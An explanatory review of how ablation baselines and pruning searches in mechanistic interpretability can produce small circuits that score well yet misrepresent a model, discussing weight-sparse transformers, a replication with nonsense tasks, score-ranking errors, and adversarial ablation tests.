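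## When a search finds circuits under a chosen baseline

The choice of baseline affects the scores of circuits chosen in advance. The problem gets worse when an algorithm searches for the smallest circuit that still performs a task, because the algorithm also chooses which components to ablate. Errors from ablating different components can cancel, so the search can keep a circuit that produces the right output even if the intact model doesn't work that way.

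Suppose three components decide between a question mark and a full stop by adding to the logit difference d:

| Sentence | A | B | C | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Statement | −4 | −3 | 3 | −4 |

B and C always cancel, so A determines the intact model's output. If the dataset contains as many questions as statements, each component has a mean of 0, and zero and mean ablation are the same. Ablating A and C leaves d at 3 on questions and −3 on statements. B alone therefore produces the right mark every time, and a search that checks only the choice of mark could return B as the whole mechanism.

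The number of possible circuits grows from eight with three components to about 10³⁰ with a hundred. Even if only a tiny fraction of them work by accident, an efficient search may find one.

### Pruning weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train small transformers on Python code and force most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which should make its role easier to work out. They study 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

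The nodes in their circuits are single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream. Pruning gives every node an on-off switch, and gradient descent sets the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node that stays on. A node that is off takes its mean value over the pretraining data. At the same task loss, the resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from a dense model that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

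In an appendix, Gao and colleagues explain why they did not use resampling. In early experiments, causal scrubbing's requirement that an irrelevant node can take any value from the training data was alone much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They also tried activation patching between paired prompts, which made good scores easier to get but left out parts of the mechanism. For example, in one task the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies the name.

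They also answer Redwood Research's objections to ablating with the mean. They argue that an unusual value matters only if the circuit depends on the ablated node, and that it should then hurt performance much more often than help. Mean ablation might therefore make circuits look larger than they are, but would rarely make them look smaller. They also ablated the circuit and left everything else intact, to guard against the loss of variation that the model needs, and this severely damaged performance. They concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, and that full confidence will require some variant of it.

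Pruning selects the sets of nodes for which the ablation does little harm or even helps. So although it is plausible that unusual values usually hurt for a random set, that is little evidence about the circuits pruning returns. Ablating the circuit itself is a better safeguard. In the three-component example, it would cast doubt on B, because the model still picks the right mark without B. However, passing this check shows only that the model needs the nodes, which may behave differently once everything around them has changed.

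### Drori's replication

In February 2026, Drori published *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication using two-layer models trained on simple stories. The punctuation task also comes from this paper. The main finding mostly held. At the same loss, weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, and two of the three sparse models did on the punctuation task. The circuits also looked easy to interpret. But Drori pruned with zero ablation instead of mean ablation, and four tests suggested that the circuits misrepresented the models.

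One test applied pruning to a nonsense task. In the ordinary version, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". In the nonsense version, the right answer is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the nonsense task with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the ordinary task at a similar loss. The model represents the gender of names, but there is no reason for it to connect gender with "is" and "when", so pruning presumably created that connection through which parts it removed.

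Another test compared attention patterns. In the intact model, the head in the pronoun circuit attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit leaves out the nodes that compute this pattern, so its head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because it keeps only value nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. With n tokens, the head's output is roughly the name's value divided by n, which still shows whether the name is male or female. In the intact model, the head also carries other values, so it needs to attend strongly to the name.

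Pruning also changed the roles of individual nodes. One node in a punctuation circuit separated questions from statements after pruning, but in the intact model its activation on the last token did not predict the sentence type. A node in another circuit tracked the gender of the first name only after pruning. Calling the first node a question detector would therefore be accurate only for the pruned network.

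The last test concerned a simplified IOI task in which the model chooses between "him" and "her". Drori pruned only on sentences whose two names had opposite genders. Two rules fit these sentences, and they disagree when the genders match:

| Sentence | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged … | him | him |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged … | him | her |

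The names in the second row are both male in this dataset, so "him" is correct. The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender sentences and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits with a loss below 0.15. Many of them gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, as the second rule would. This is partly because of the data, since both rules gave the same answers on the training sentences. But the search was supposed to find the model's own rule, and a low loss did not ensure that it did.

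### How normalisation helps a small circuit

Drori also found that a small circuit can score better than it should by shrinking the residual stream, because the model divides the stream by its size before the output. Suppose many nodes together add 2 in the direction of the right answer, and the stream has size 10. The signal after division is 0.2. If a pruned circuit adds only 0.4 but shrinks the stream to size 1, its signal is 0.4, twice as strong. Fixing the divisors at their values in the intact model prevents this, and circuits then needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. This fix improved accuracy on same-gender sentences for a larger model but reduced it for a smaller one, so normalisation does not explain all the failures.

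### Does zero or the mean give smaller circuits?

Drori chose zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss, but later doubted that choice. Drori writes that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it needed about 100 nodes for pronoun matching. The four tests therefore show that pruning can fail under zero ablation. They don't establish that the circuits of Gao and colleagues fail in the same way, since those circuits also came from different models and tasks. However, the cancellation in the three-component example works equally well under zero or mean ablation.

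A commenter on the post was surprised by the difference in size because they had generally found smaller circuits with the mean. Neither side explains the disagreement. Zero is a less unusual value in these models than in most, because they are designed so that about three-quarters of the values at each node location are zero on any input. A smaller circuit is not evidence for a better baseline, since a baseline that makes accidental solutions easier to find would also give smaller circuits.

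*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) predicts that both constants would produce circuits that compensate for the ablation, so it uses paired ablation, which requires matched pairs.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

A better search algorithm will not help if the score favours the wrong circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by comparing circuits of equal size on both a score and a behavioural test. The score was how closely a circuit's output distribution matched the full model's under resampling, mean or zero ablation. The behavioural test, always run under resampling ablation, was how often the circuit gave the model's answer on new prompts or, for Greater-Than, how often it chose a later year.

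To separate scoring from searching, the candidate circuits were made by swapping random components in and out of known circuits. The table shows how often the candidate with worse behaviour had the higher score.

| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

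On Greater-Than under zero ablation, the score chose the wrong circuit more often than chance, and the chosen circuits were on average 25.5 percentage points worse. Resampling has an advantage in this comparison because the behavioural test also uses it, so the table does not prove that resampling is the best baseline. The errors in the resampling column are more informative because the score and the test use the same kind of replacement there.

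Among circuits found by four search methods, the error rate under resampling was between 13.2% and 24.4%. This is higher than for the random edits, perhaps because the search exploits the score, or perhaps because the circuits it finds are closer in quality and easier to confuse. Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the changed inputs that the remaining components receive. They restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent cases, which corrected the ranking in 96. Because the cases were not a random sample, this shows that changed inputs contribute to the errors but does not establish that they cause 96% of them.

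### Letting an adversary choose what to ablate

In another comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on splitting a network's weights into parts proposes a stricter test. The usual test ablates every excluded component at once. If those components don't matter, the behaviour should also survive ablating any subset of them. The stricter test therefore uses a second optimisation process, called an adversary, to search for the subset whose ablation damages the behaviour most.

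In the three-component example, d on a question depends on the choice as follows:

| What the adversary ablates | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Both excluded components | 4 | 3 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 |
| C only | 7 | 7 |
| The other excluded component only | 1 | 0 |

The values for statements are the same with the sign reversed. Circuit A always gives the right mark. Circuit B fails when the adversary ablates A but leaves C in place, because C then cancels B as it does in the intact model. Under the stricter requirement that d stay at 4, the circuit would have to include all three components.

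With many components, nobody can try every choice, so the adversary uses gradients. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also allow partial ablation. Each component keeps a fraction

m = g + (1 − g)r

of its contribution. The search sets g, which is 1 for a component it keeps and 0 for one it excludes. The adversary sets r anywhere from 0 to 1. A kept component always has m = 1, while the adversary controls m completely for an excluded one. The search lowers the loss by adjusting g, and the adversary raises it by adjusting r.

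An unrestricted adversary can also break a correct circuit. Suppose 10,000 irrelevant components each add 0.01 or −0.01 to the output, with random signs. Their sum typically has a magnitude of about 1. An adversary can raise it to about 50 by ablating only the negative ones. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary apply the same ablations to every input in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition. A component that adds 0.01 on one text may subtract it on another, so the adversary gains little from random noise and has to find faults that affect many inputs.

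### Tests on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues apply this to parameter decomposition, which splits each weight matrix into many simple parts and looks for the few that matter on a given input. They decomposed a model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 matter for each token.

In "The princess lost her crown", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers searched for the parts behind this prediction with and without an adversary. The table shows the probability of "her" under three ways of treating the excluded parts.

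| Search | Parts kept | Ablated as in the simple search | Random partial ablation | Adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| With adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six parts form two plausible pathways. One carries the information that "princess" is female, and the other detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. They still predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess", so a simple test on a new prompt would not have revealed the problem. The pathways are also among the strongest in the larger graph, so the small graph is partly right. But it leaves out most of the parts involved, including whatever suppresses competing predictions, which may be why it is more confident than the model. Random ablation during the search did not solve the problem either, as it produced a graph of 14 parts that also fell below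 0.0005 under the adversary.

A second example independently supports the adversarial test. For the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. Removing the outputs of the first of its later attention layers from the full model lowers this to 0.015, so the layer matters. Removing the same outputs from the pruned graph lowers the probability to 0.021 under adversarial ablation, which agrees with the full model, but leaves it near 1 under ordinary ablation.

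The evidence has limits. Each graph covers a single prompt, so making the adversary use one choice for a whole batch restricts it little. The adversary took only four optimisation steps, which limits how finely it could exploit noise, and the larger graph had been trained against the same kind of attack. The full decomposition also breaks under stronger attacks. On a batch of 128 texts, its divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is enough, but they suggest asking for robustness to the ablations that people might realistically perform.

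Their method avoids choosing a replacement activation, but a fully ablated part still contributes zero, so some choice of baseline remains. Vigouroux and Sharkey's later method, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decomposes only what a model uses on chosen inputs and puts the rest into one large component. They report finding reproducible and faithful circuits in small language models, with less compute than decomposing everything.

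A post announcing the 2026 work, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, says the results cast some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, including those that use random ablation or resampling without an adversary. The experiments justify testing those methods, but they don't show that any published circuit is false.

### A nonsense task and held-out prompts

One simpler check, which needs neither an adversary nor matched pairs, is to repeat the search on a task the model does not perform. For the punctuation data, a researcher could require a full stop after every question and a question mark after every statement, then run the same search with the same baseline and the same amount of tuning. If the reversed task needs almost as few nodes as the real one, the small size of the real circuit is weak evidence that the model uses it. Drori's result of 30 nodes, against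 10 for the real task, suggests that the real task has some advantage, but not that all 10 nodes play their original roles.

The second is to list the rules that would fit the search data and test the circuit on prompts where they disagree. Held-out prompts from the same template are not enough, as the pronoun example shows. In the punctuation task, the word "why" might predict a question mark in the search data. The statement "I know why you want that key" would then distinguish a rule based on that word from one based on word order. The circuit's answer should be compared with the full model's answer, even if the full model is wrong.

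Gao and colleagues found a circuit for closing nested lists in Python that averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. If the model works this way, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Because the researchers used the circuit to predict a failure of the full model, this result supports the circuit much more strongly than a low loss on familiar prompts would.

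Adding the model's mistakes to the search data may not make a circuit reproduce them as reliably as correct answers. Zhang and colleagues found that errors made up between 4.9% and 41.1% of the search examples in six benchmark settings. In one setting, where 430 of the 1,119 examples were errors, circuits of most sizes still reproduced errors less reliably. Giving errors more weight only partly closed the gap. Makou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which many published circuits failed strict tests of sufficiency and necessity, or generalised poorly to examples chosen to break them.

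### Circuits of individual neurons

The commenter who proposed the adversary also suspects that recent work on neurons has the same problem, but has not verified this. The clearest case to examine is the 2026 study by Arora and colleagues, which evaluates circuits of MLP neurons with mean ablation. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement. The model has more than 450,000 such neurons, so the test replaces nearly all of them at once. The attention layers keep running, so the 200 neurons are not a complete mechanism by themselves.

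Their method leaves less room for accidental cancellation than learned pruning does. It scores each neuron using gradients in the intact model and keeps the highest-scoring ones, without searching for the combination of ablations that gives the best result. The researchers also evaluated the circuits on 40 sentence pairs that they had not used for scoring. Those pairs came from the same templates, however, so testing on them would not distinguish between two rules that both fit the templates.

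When the researchers selected neurons without partner sentences, neurons inside the MLPs still gave much smaller circuits than the MLPs' outputs did, whether the final test replaced the excluded neurons' activations with means or zeros. This agreement makes the comparison more credible, but both tests ablate all the excluded neurons together, so neither would reveal a pair whose ablation effects cancel when both are removed.

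Steering experiments provide better evidence that some neurons matter in the intact model, because they leave the rest of the network running. The researchers multiplied the activations of six small groups of neurons while the model answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For five of the groups, this changed the model's top answer in ways that matched the group's supposed role. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing one neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions. The researchers chose the multiplier for each group from a range of −4 to 4, and extreme values may activate pathways that the model does not normally use. They also selected the 23 neurons in these groups by hand from 257 high-scoring neurons.

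Arora and colleagues have shown that small sets of neurons can preserve a templated behaviour when the others are held at constant values, and that some neurons influence answers in an otherwise intact model. The mean-ablated circuits may work through accidental cancellation, but this is only a suspicion. A direct test would compare each kept neuron's activations before and after the ablation, as Drori did, and then let an adversary restore some of the excluded neurons. The adversary would have to restore the same neurons across many sentences. Otherwise, with hundreds of thousands to choose from, it could probably break any circuit by accumulating noise.
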